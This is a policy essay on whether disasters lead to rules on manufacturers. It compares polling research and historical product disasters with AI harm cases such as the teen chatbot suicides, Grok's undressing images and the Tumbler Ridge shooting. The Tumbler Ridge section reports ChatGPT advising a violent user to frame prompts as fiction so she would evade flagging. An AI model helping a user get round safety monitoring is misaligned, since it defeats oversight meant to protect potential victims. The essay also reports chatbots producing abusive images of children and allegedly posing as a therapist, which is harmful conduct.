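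The two rounds are not a controlled comparison, because participants were not randomly assigned to a script. Engagious also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged in the script that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, as could two more weeks of news. Engagious gives no participant numbers or dial scores. It was also looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, so it had a reason to look favourably on one that seemed to work.

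Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in before their session, although by the August round about a month had passed since Hugging Face disclosed it. An incident can frighten people who spend several minutes hearing about it in detail but have little effect on the country as a whole. A disaster that killed people or cut off electricity would probably reach many more people without a moderator's help.

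### Which harms move people

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which of 18 messages about AI would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages and asked which were the most and least compelling.

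Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, which had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last. The method only ranks messages against one another, so a low score does not mean a message has no effect. The researchers are not neutral, because they want to build public support for AI rules, but their result goes against the message many campaigners on AI risk have favoured.

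The dial test result looks different, because in those tests an account of a machine escaping its developer's control made catastrophe more believable. The two results are consistent if people respond more to concrete events than to predictions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers some support for this from Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters on AI risk and the Bletchley Park summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. But searches measure curiosity, and a person who looks up AI regulation may oppose it.

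Trippenbach and colleagues may be too hopeful in expecting public anger about jobs and children to create demand for broader rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Lawmakers can respond to a child's death with age limits on companion chatbots, and to layoffs with retraining schemes, neither of which requires developers to test their models. Participants in the researchers' focus groups also rarely connected threats to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

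### What kind of rule people want

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between proposals in nine pairs, which covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. This random variation shows how much each feature affected people's choices.

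Across the seven countries, people chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but by only about three points each. Americans favoured safety and government rules but had no clear preference between national and international ones. In the workplace, respondents overall had no clear preference between government and company rules.

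People who saw AI as riskier also had a stronger preference for safety. This suggests that a frightening incident could strengthen that preference, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not test this, because they only compared people who already held different views. They note that opinion on nuclear power has been very sensitive to major events.

Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, surveyed about 1,400 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States, who each judged four of 48 AI systems. The systems ranged from a tool that summarises books to one, prohibited by the Act, that helps police predict crimes from people's personalities. Participants could choose to ban each system, regulate it "in some way" or leave it unregulated. For every system, including the harmless-looking ones, most chose regulation. For some systems that the Act prohibits,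 only about one in four wanted a ban.

Lima and colleagues take this as support for minimum standards that apply to all AI. Some of that support may come from the question's wording, since "regulated in some way" was a vague middle option that committed respondents to little. The study also left out the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. Its participants wanted broad rules, but a lawmaker could satisfy them with separate rules for policing, hiring and schools. Lundgren and Tallberg's three features also don't include whether to regulate the developer or the deployer. The AI Policy Institute's questions about the most advanced models are better evidence on frontier rules, but the institute did not ask people to choose between those and application rules.

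### Comparing polls before and after July 2026

Few polls seem to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the break-in. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has reported that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, is well placed to do so. Its *Topline Report* (2026) gives answers to the same core questions from two surveys, one in February and March and the other from 16 June to 19 July. The second survey ended two days before OpenAI identified the models as its own, so it is a good baseline. A third survey with the same wording would show whether opinion changed.

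Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, after the break-in. Nearly two years of layoffs, lawsuits and new products separate the two surveys, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the break-in.

Opinion was also changing for other reasons. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten people in the same poll said AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a September 2024 YouGov poll in which 72 percent wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points in a year without a disaster.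 But the University of Maryland found that Americans' support for a treaty against autonomous weapons fell from 81 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2025.

A small difference between a June poll and an October poll would therefore be weak evidence about the break-in's effect on opinion, and a difference in wording could easily hide that effect. Changing the alternative offered in the AI Policy Institute's data centre question moved answers by 19 points, about twice the effect that Jungherr and colleagues found from reading about deception.

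### What a better experiment would vary

An adequate experiment would randomly vary the type of harm, the party at fault and the severity. The harm could be a break-in by AI agents, a power cut or a bank failure. The fault could lie with a criminal user, a careless deployer or a developer that ignored its own tests. A version with a careful developer would fill the gap that the blame experiments left. Severity could range from a near-miss to many deaths. A control group would read nothing about AI.

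Three harms, three parties at fault and two levels of severity make 18 versions. Researchers could combine all the readers who saw the same party at fault and compare them with the rest, so they would not need a huge group for each version. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point change in support for a rule that half the public favors, they would need about 1,600 people in each group they compare. That comes to 4,800 readers and 1,600 controls. The total of 6,400 is about 44 percent more than Jungherr and colleagues recruited for their second experiment. Testing whether fault matters more for some harms than for others would take a larger sample.

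The questions would matter as much as the stories. Participants should have to choose between a frontier rule and an application rule for the same harm, such as mandatory model testing or tighter security rules for banks. They should also say how strongly they prefer it and where AI ranks among the problems that decide their vote. Some should then read the company's response, and all should answer again a few weeks later, since Congress and state legislatures rarely vote on a bill right after a disaster.

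## When past disasters led to rules on manufacturers

Disasters outside AI show what legislatures do after the initial anger passes. Scholars of regulation commonly say that new laws follow tragedies and scandals. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) presents this as an alternative to capture theory, in which industries obtain the rules that suit them. But this explanation does not predict whom a new law will bind. A poisoned medicine can lead to duties on the company that made it, longer prison terms for poisoners, or both. The table compares American cases in which the product itself was dangerous with cases in which somebody used an ordinary product to kill, and also includes the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island.

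| Event | What went wrong | Harm | Main legal response | Delay | Was a bill pending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Product | More than 100 deaths | Makers must prove a drug safe before sale (1938) | 8 months | Yes, for five years |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Product | 17 affected births reported among US trial patients, over 10,000 worldwide | Makers must also prove that a drug works (1962) | 3 months after the US press took it up | Yes |
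| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Product | 346 deaths | Stricter aircraft certification (2020) | 21 months after the second crash | No |
| Tylenol poisonings, 1982 | Misuse | 7 deaths | Makers must use tamper-resistant packaging (1982) | 5 weeks | No, but the regulator already had the power |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Misuse | 168 deaths | Law on sales of ammonium nitrate (2007) | Over 12 years | Yes, but not on fertiliser |
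| Columbine and other mass shootings | Misuse | 13 deaths at Columbine in 1999, many more since | Gun makers shielded from most lawsuits (2005) | 6 years after Columbine | Yes, with the industry's support |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Equipment and operators | No immediate deaths | Stricter rules on running reactors | Months to years | No, but the regulator already had the power |

The death toll of a disaster is a poor guide to the government's response. Seven deaths from poisoning led to a federal rule on manufacturers within five weeks, whereas the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, led to a law on fertiliser sales that still had no final rule 24 years after the attack.

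### When the product was at fault

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against streptococcal infections, by dissolving the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history in the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that the medicine killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. Selling a toxic medicine was legal. The FDA could seize this one only because its name included the word "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it.

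By then, a bill to replace the 1906 drug law had spent five years in Congress. According to the FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, the public outcry pushed the bill through and reshaped its drug provisions. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. The new law required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, which is the closest historical parallel to a rule requiring frontier models to be tested before release.

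Earlier drug deaths had not led to new rules on manufacturers. Ballentine quotes the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complaining that dinitrophenol was still killing and blinding patients, and that cinchophen, a common rheumatism remedy, had caused fatal liver damage. Those deaths came slowly and from several products, whereas Massengill's medicine killed its victims within two months, and the American Medical Association's laboratory isolated the poison within days of the first reports.

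The United States largely escaped harm from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in babies. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed it, kept asking the company Richardson-Merrell for better evidence of safety, and the drug never went on sale. But the company had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for what amounted to an unregulated trial. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 Americans took them. At least 207 of them were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities.

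Senator Estes Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962, partly to revive a drug bill that was losing momentum. The bill became law that October. Its best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Other provisions were more relevant. They required companies to give the FDA a detailed plan before testing a drug on people, and they ended automatic approval when the agency failed to object in time. Congress took most of its remedy from Kefauver's existing proposals.

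It was hard to deny how close the United States had come to disaster, because thousands of families in Europe had suffered the harm that most Americans escaped. A near-miss with AI would be as convincing only if another country had already had the full disaster.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the most recent of these cases, and the most like AI because the fault lay partly in software. Two of the airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. According to World of Aviation, a House committee found that Boeing had withheld "crucial information" from regulators and airlines and had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots.

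Boeing had also done much of the checking itself. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes a system in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft companies carry out tests and inspections on its behalf. The FAA office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had a staff of about 40. As late as 2018, Congress ordered the agency to speed up certification and make full use of company employees.

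After the crashes, Congress passed a 2020 law that repealed two of the 2018 provisions, required manufacturers to set up formal systems for managing safety risks, and made it illegal to put undue pressure on the employees who certify aircraft for the FAA. No reform bill was ready when the planes crashed, which probably explains some of the delay in passing the law. According to JURIST's *US House approves legislation reforming FAA aircraft certification process* (2020), senators introduced a bill only in June 2020, though the House passed its own version unanimously that November. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) reports that only eight of the 346 people killed were American. Harm abroad was enough to change American law because the manufacturer was American, as most developers of frontier models are.

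### When someone misused the product

On 29 September 1982 people around Chicago began to die after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, a painkiller. Somebody had bought or taken bottles from shops, filled some capsules with cyanide and put the bottles back. HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) reports that investigators cleared the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, and that nobody has been convicted of the murders. The bottles met every federal packaging requirement.

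The FDA nevertheless issued a rule on 5 November requiring makers of nearly all non-prescription drugs to use packaging that shows signs of tampering. It did not need a new law, because the 1938 act and its later amendments already let it set manufacturing standards. Congress separately passed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act in 1983, which punishes people who tamper with products. Blaming a criminal therefore did not stop the government from placing duties on companies.

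Manufacturers wanted the tamper-resistant packaging rule. Johnson & Johnson (1982) told the health secretary that regulation was necessary "to restore consumer confidence" and to allow nationwide sales. Local governments had begun to set their own requirements, and Cook County, which includes Chicago, already required sealed containers. Hamm (1983), in *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, notes that the federal rule overrode such local ones. She also cites the FDA's estimate that the packaging would cost one to two cents a unit, or $20 million to $40 million a year. In her survey, drug companies raised their prices by much more than their costs per package rose.

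The industry supported only the cheap fix. Capsules remained easy to open, and three more people died in 1986. Johnson & Johnson replaced its capsules with solid caplets that year, but the drug makers' trade association fought attempts to legislate against capsules, as Pink Sheet's *PA Forestalled Congressionally Mandated Ad Warnings for Aspirin Products in Lobbying Effort* records. After two more deaths in 1991, the FDA considered a ban. Its *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) explains that it proposed sealing the capsules instead because many people find them easiest to swallow and some medicines work only in that form.

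By contrast, the law Congress passed after the Oklahoma City bombing did not restrict fertiliser sales. On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh destroyed a federal building in the city with a truck bomb made largely from ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. Police had him in custody within hours. Congress was already considering a counterterrorism bill, and the law it passed a year later widened federal powers against terrorism and restricted prisoners' appeals, including those of people on death row.

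Congress returned to the subject in December 2007, when it told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate the sale and transfer of ammonium nitrate. The statute gave the department one year to issue a final rule (PolicyRisk, *Deadlines for Regulations*). The department's proposed rule, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), appeared more than two years after that deadline. *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (Medill National Security Zone, 2015) reports that a senator was still urging the department to finish in August 2015. It adds that some impatient states had passed their own rules, and that experts expected criminals to shop across state lines. A June 2019 technical report described by the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, still concerned only a proposed rule.

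Even a finished rule would have governed who could buy the fertiliser and how sellers checked them, not what the manufacturer put in it. Bombers can also switch ingredients, so a strict rule on one chemical would have prevented less than its sponsors hoped. A study that CISA summarises ranks a list of chemicals that people use in homemade explosives.

From 1998, New Orleans, Chicago and other cities sued gun makers over the cost of shootings. Congress sided with the makers in 2005, when it passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which barred most lawsuits against makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Victims can still sue over a defective gun or a maker's knowing breach of a law on sales or marketing. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used the marketing exception to win $73 million from the insurers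 of the gun maker Remington in 2022. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, that year, Congress tightened background checks on buyers under 21.

In 1994 Congress banned gun makers from producing certain semi-automatic weapons for civilian sale, but the ban expired after ten years. A shooter uses a gun for what it was built to do, so after a shooting there is usually no fault that the manufacturer should have caught. Some later incidents led to rules on the organisations that were attacked or whose materials or systems were involved. Laboratories faced new rules after the 2001 anthrax letters, and pipeline operators did after the 2021 Colonial Pipeline hack. Stock exchanges did too after the 2010 flash crash, which did not begin with an attack.

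### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault, made worse by further equipment failures and operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination, calls the radiation release negligible, but about 140,000 people left the area. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

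After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission's report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to overhaul operator training, emergency planning and the design of controls. In December 1979 the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which compared plants with one another and pressed the weaker ones to improve. Regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. The accident wasn't the only reason, since utilities had been cancelling reactors before 1979.

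The Three Mile Island accident supports the idea that fear can lead to regulation even without casualties. It is weaker evidence that an AI accident would lead to rules on frontier developers, because most of the new duties concerned how utilities trained their staff and ran their plants, and a utility is closer to a deployer than to a developer. The American nuclear industry also already had a regulator that could license, inspect and shut down reactors. As in the hospital case, a similar scare over an AI system that ran a power grid would probably lead to rules on grid operators.

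### The conditions and their exceptions

These cases suggest that a disaster is more likely to lead to rules on manufacturers when users could not have seen the defect, the manufacturers are few and easy to identify, they can fix the problem cheaply at the factory, somebody has already drafted a bill, and organised opposition is weak. None of these conditions holds in every case.

Advice to users is useless when a defect is hidden. Parents could not have known that the raspberry-flavoured medicine contained antifreeze, and pilots could not train for software they had never heard of. The Tylenol poisonings led to rules even though the capsules left the factory in good order. But buyers could not see the cyanide either, so a better condition may be that users could not have protected themselves. Dinitrophenol's dangers were also hidden from patients, yet years of injuries led to no law, so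 a hidden danger was not always enough.

The number of manufacturers probably matters more to whether a regulator can enforce a rule than to whether the rule passes. Lawmakers can more easily write rules for a few large companies, and Elias notes that Boeing and Airbus together control a large majority of sales of big passenger jets. But the packaging rule covered an industry in which Hamm counted 82 manufacturers, with about two billion packages a year. Congress protected gun makers even though they are easy to identify, since federal law requires them to mark each gun with a serial number and the maker's name.

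A cheap fix clearly helped bring about rules after the Tylenol murders, but the 1962 drug amendments were costly. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide*. Other causes may have contributed to the fall, but critics also blamed the law for higher prices. Lawmakers seem willing to impose heavy costs on a manufacturer that sold something dangerous. The FDA's decision to keep capsules suggests that the cost of the fix matters much more when a criminal did the harm.

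Congress passes a law faster after a disaster if a bill has already been drafted. It took eight months after the elixir deaths and three after the thalidomide stories, but 21 for the 737 MAX, when it had no drafted bill to start from. A drafted bill is not enough by itself, since the drug bill had gone nowhere for five years before the elixir deaths. Even a signed law with a deadline can fail to produce a rule, as happened with ammonium nitrate.

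Opposition to regulation is often weak for commercial reasons. The Option Space recounts how chemical companies fought limits on ozone-destroying gases for a decade, until DuPont had profitable substitutes and changed sides. But a lack of opponents does not guarantee action. HSToday reports that federal security rules for chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 and that an attempt to revive them never reached the House floor, although the industry and members of both parties had asked for renewal. Conversely, the 1994 weapons ban passed despite a powerful gun lobby, though the ban expired while the lobby was still active.

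The list should also include a sixth condition, an institution that can act. The Option Space reaches this conclusion from international cases. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments agreed two binding conventions within five months, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them. Domestic cases also support the condition. The FDA commissioner had no power over drug manufacturing in 1937, but Congress gave the agency that power decades before the Tylenol deaths, so it could act five weeks after them.

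### Where the comparison with AI holds

Few companies make frontier models, and the public already knows the largest by name. Customers cannot inspect a model for dangerous behaviour, so they depend on the developer's tests, much as airlines depended on Boeing's. If a developer's own agent caused a disaster without a criminal directing it, the nearest precedents would be the elixir and the 737 MAX, both of which led to duties on manufacturers.

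Proving the defect would be harder. A laboratory could isolate diethylene glycol from a bottle, and anyone could repeat the test on another bottle from the same batch. A model can respond differently to the same request, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure. The Option Space points out that they would also have to separate the model's behaviour from deployment choices and deliberate misuse. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's own test records and logs. The House committee took 18 months to establish what Boeing had known, even though two planes had crashed and the fleet was grounded. Rules that make developers keep and report such records before a disaster would shorten the investigation.

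The larger difficulty, especially after a crime, is that frontier models have many legitimate uses. Ammonium nitrate is used in fertilizer as well as bombs, and a model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software can also help the bank repair them. A foil seal doesn't make a painkiller less useful, but a safeguard that blocks attack code can also block legitimate security work, as Hugging Face's chief executive complained after the July 2026 break-in. Developers would probably accept incident reports and monitoring for obvious abuse, which are a small burden, and resist limits on what their models can do. Drug makers similarly accepted sealed boxes but resisted a ban on capsules.

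Federal law on frontier models is closer to drug law in 1937 than in 1982, because no American agency has the standing power over these models that the FDA had over medicines when the Tylenol victims died. State laws may provide some of the pressure for a national rule instead. Developers that face separate requirements in California, New York and Illinois have the same reason to want one national rule as Johnson & Johnson did when Cook County passed its ordinance. A national rule that overrides state laws could be stricter or weaker than they are, depending on what developers ask for and how frightened Congress is.

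The Tylenol case also suggests what could happen to a careful developer, which the blame experiments did not cover. Johnson & Johnson had met every standard and investigators had cleared it, but it still had to change its packaging. A developer with good safeguards could likewise face new duties after a criminal got past them, provided someone could name a cheap additional safeguard that would have stopped him.

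## AI harms that were blamed on the model maker

AI developers have taken most of the blame for some deaths and injuries and very little for others. In the best-known incidents since 2018, the same company or group built the AI and ran the product. These cases therefore don't show how people would judge a developer whose model did harm inside another firm's product, as in the hospital case.

### Two self-driving cars

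On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk, and had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone.

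Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber had no criminal liability. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The safety board found that her distraction was the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers. Days before the crash, an Uber manager had emailed executives to warn that the test cars kept having accidents. Vasquez is a better example of Elish's moral crumple zone than anyone in the blame experiments.

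Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was treated more harshly for an accident that killed nobody. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. The chief executive resigned in November. A year later Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis soon afterwards.

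A human driver caused the first collision but fled, and the robotaxi was empty, so Cruise was almost the only party left to blame. Its silence about the dragging probably hurt the company more than the dragging itself. The state could also act quickly because driverless cars need a permit, which it could suspend without a new law.

### Chatbots and the deaths of teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She claimed that it had no proper safeguards to keep him from growing attached to a chatbot, and that the app responded inadequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Garcia also told Congress that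 the chatbot had posed as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist (CBS News, *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*).

Garcia also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and let her argue that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. That argument could have extended blame from the company that ran an app to a company that supplied its technology. The defendants settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, along with four similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, so no jury heard the argument. Character.AI had by then stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company is now bankrupt and mentions its weak revenue as well as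 the lawsuits.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, relying on the company's own records. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes their claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence. They say the conversations continued as the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age.

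OpenAI denies the allegations. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's argument that any harm came from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. A court may accept some of that argument, but the public is less likely to, because it means blaming a dead boy, and it is hard to believe his use was unforeseeable if OpenAI's software had flagged him 377 times.

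No jury seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a death. The closest thing to a ruling came in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suit by Soelberg's estate go ahead, deciding only that it differed enough from a state suit on behalf of his mother's estate for the two to run in parallel. The state suit has since joined a dozen others against OpenAI, and new ones keep arriving. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes one from October, in which the parents allege that 23 days before he died, their son asked ChatGPT about ending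 his life, and that OpenAI alerted nobody.

### Grok's images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs, including children, on request and post the result. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

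X blamed its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Users had asked for every image, and many had probably broken the law. But they were numerous, scattered and often anonymous, while X's owner was one of the most famous people in the world. X's own conduct also looked bad. Vergnolle notes that EU law already required the company to assess the risks of its service each year, and that none of its three reports mentioned Grok. One of them classed child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

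Regulators have investigated the company but have been slow to reach a verdict. In September Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It had been investigating X since January and by mid-October had still not decided whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's inquiry was also open in December. Meanwhile, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented.

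### When the user was the attacker

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the fireworks and fuel he had packed into it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff called it the first such case he knew of on American soil. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only publicly available information and had warned him against illegal acts. The matter mostly ended there. Livelsberger had planned everything himself, and there was no sign that OpenAI had noticed his questions beforehand.

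The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 is harder to classify. An 18-year-old killed eight people, including five students at the town's secondary school, and then herself. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's safety staff had flagged her violent prompts several months earlier and that the company had banned her account but had not told the police. OpenAI said that the conversations had not shown a credible and imminent threat, which was its threshold for a referral.

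In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* published parts of her chats. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine reported that OpenAI had banned her first account over talk of attacking a famous mall, and that she had then used a second one. On that account, ChatGPT advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that the system would never flag her again. OpenAI knew about the first account, but it is unclear whether its staff noticed the second before the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company is fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce records. That dispute may delay the answer.

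Politicians have openly blamed OpenAI. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, compared the province's legal action to its earlier cases against tobacco companies. But blame could also fall on the shooter, who chose to kill, and Sharma has faced questions about earlier police contact with the family over mental health and firearms. The police have not ruled out charges, although the shooter and her main guardian are both dead.

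The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's officials to Ottawa and demanded stronger safeguards and a clearer process for reporting credible threats to the police. OpenAI then opened a direct line to the national police force's cybercrime centre and reviewed past cases. Solomon's office said it was too early to say whether this was enough. Sharma asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that companies and their managers would be held responsible for what their AI does. The justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that the province sued, but that Sharma's party has since lost an election and she has urged the incoming premier to continue the case.

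### What put the blame on the company

| Incident | Victim | What the company knew | Who else people could blame | Main blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Pedestrian | A manager had warned of frequent accidents | The safety driver | Safety driver |
| Cruise, 2023 | Pedestrian | Its video showed the dragging | A driver who fled | Cruise |
| Setzer, 2024 | User aged 14 | Allegedly, that he had expressed thoughts of self-harm in the app | Nobody obvious | Character.AI |
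| Las Vegas, 2025 | Bystanders | Nothing, as far as is known | The attacker | Attacker |
| Raine, 2025 | User aged 16 | Allegedly, 377 flagged messages | Nobody obvious | OpenAI |
| Grok, 2025–26 | People in photographs, including children | Its risk reports left Grok out | Users who asked for the images | X and its AI arm |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Eight people, five of them students | Staff had banned the shooter's account | The shooter, perhaps the police | Disputed |

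Four features recur in the cases that hurt the company: the product dealt directly with the victim, the company had been given some warning, its own records documented what happened, and the victim was a child. The Setzer and Raine cases combine most or all of these, which may be why they became the best known of the chatbot lawsuits. None of the four is necessary. For example, Cruise's victim was an adult, and the people in Grok's images had never interacted with it.

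The Uber case shows that they are not sufficient either. Uber's car hit the victim directly, a manager had given a warning, and investigators could reconstruct the software's mistakes second by second, yet prosecutors charged the driver. The number of other people to blame seems to matter at least as much as what the company did. A company is most likely to be blamed when nobody else was involved, or when the others are dead, anonymous or too young to blame. In the blame experiments, too, participants blamed each party less when more parties were involved.

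A company's records seem to matter most for blame when the user is a criminal. In both Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge, the attacker was the only person involved who was using ChatGPT, but OpenAI staff had noticed and discussed the danger before anyone died only in the Tumbler Ridge case. Safety monitoring therefore creates a legal risk for developers, because it produces flagged messages that a lawyer can later find. Without a duty to monitor and report, developers have some reason to monitor less closely.

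These are a few famous cases, and the factors tend to occur together, so nobody can say how much each one contributes. Much of the evidence about the chatbots comes from legal complaints, which plaintiffs' lawyers write to persuade.

### Why the rules covered products

Blaming the company rarely led to rules on its models. After the Setzer and Raine cases, California enacted SB 243 in October 2025. It requires anyone who offers a companion chatbot to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they could think otherwise. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. A company that trained the underlying model but doesn't offer the chatbot has no duties under this law. New York adopted a similar law in 2025.

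Newsom had signed SB 53, California's frontier law, two weeks earlier. The legislature considered both bills in the same session and addressed the deaths through the chatbot bill. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so separate deaths of individual teenagers do not meet the definition. Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless companies could rule out foreseeable harms such as encouraging self-harm.

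This pattern arose partly because the blamed companies sold the products themselves. Lawmakers could hold OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT without deciding whether the fault lay in the model or in the service built around it. The harms were also easy to define in law. A legislator can write "do not send sexual images to children" into a bill without knowing how a language model works, whereas a duty to test for dangerous capabilities needs definitions, thresholds and expert staff.

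Product rules were also often a better fit. An app that makes fake nude images from people's photographs can run on a model far below the computing thresholds in frontier laws, so a law limited to the largest developers would not have covered most such apps.

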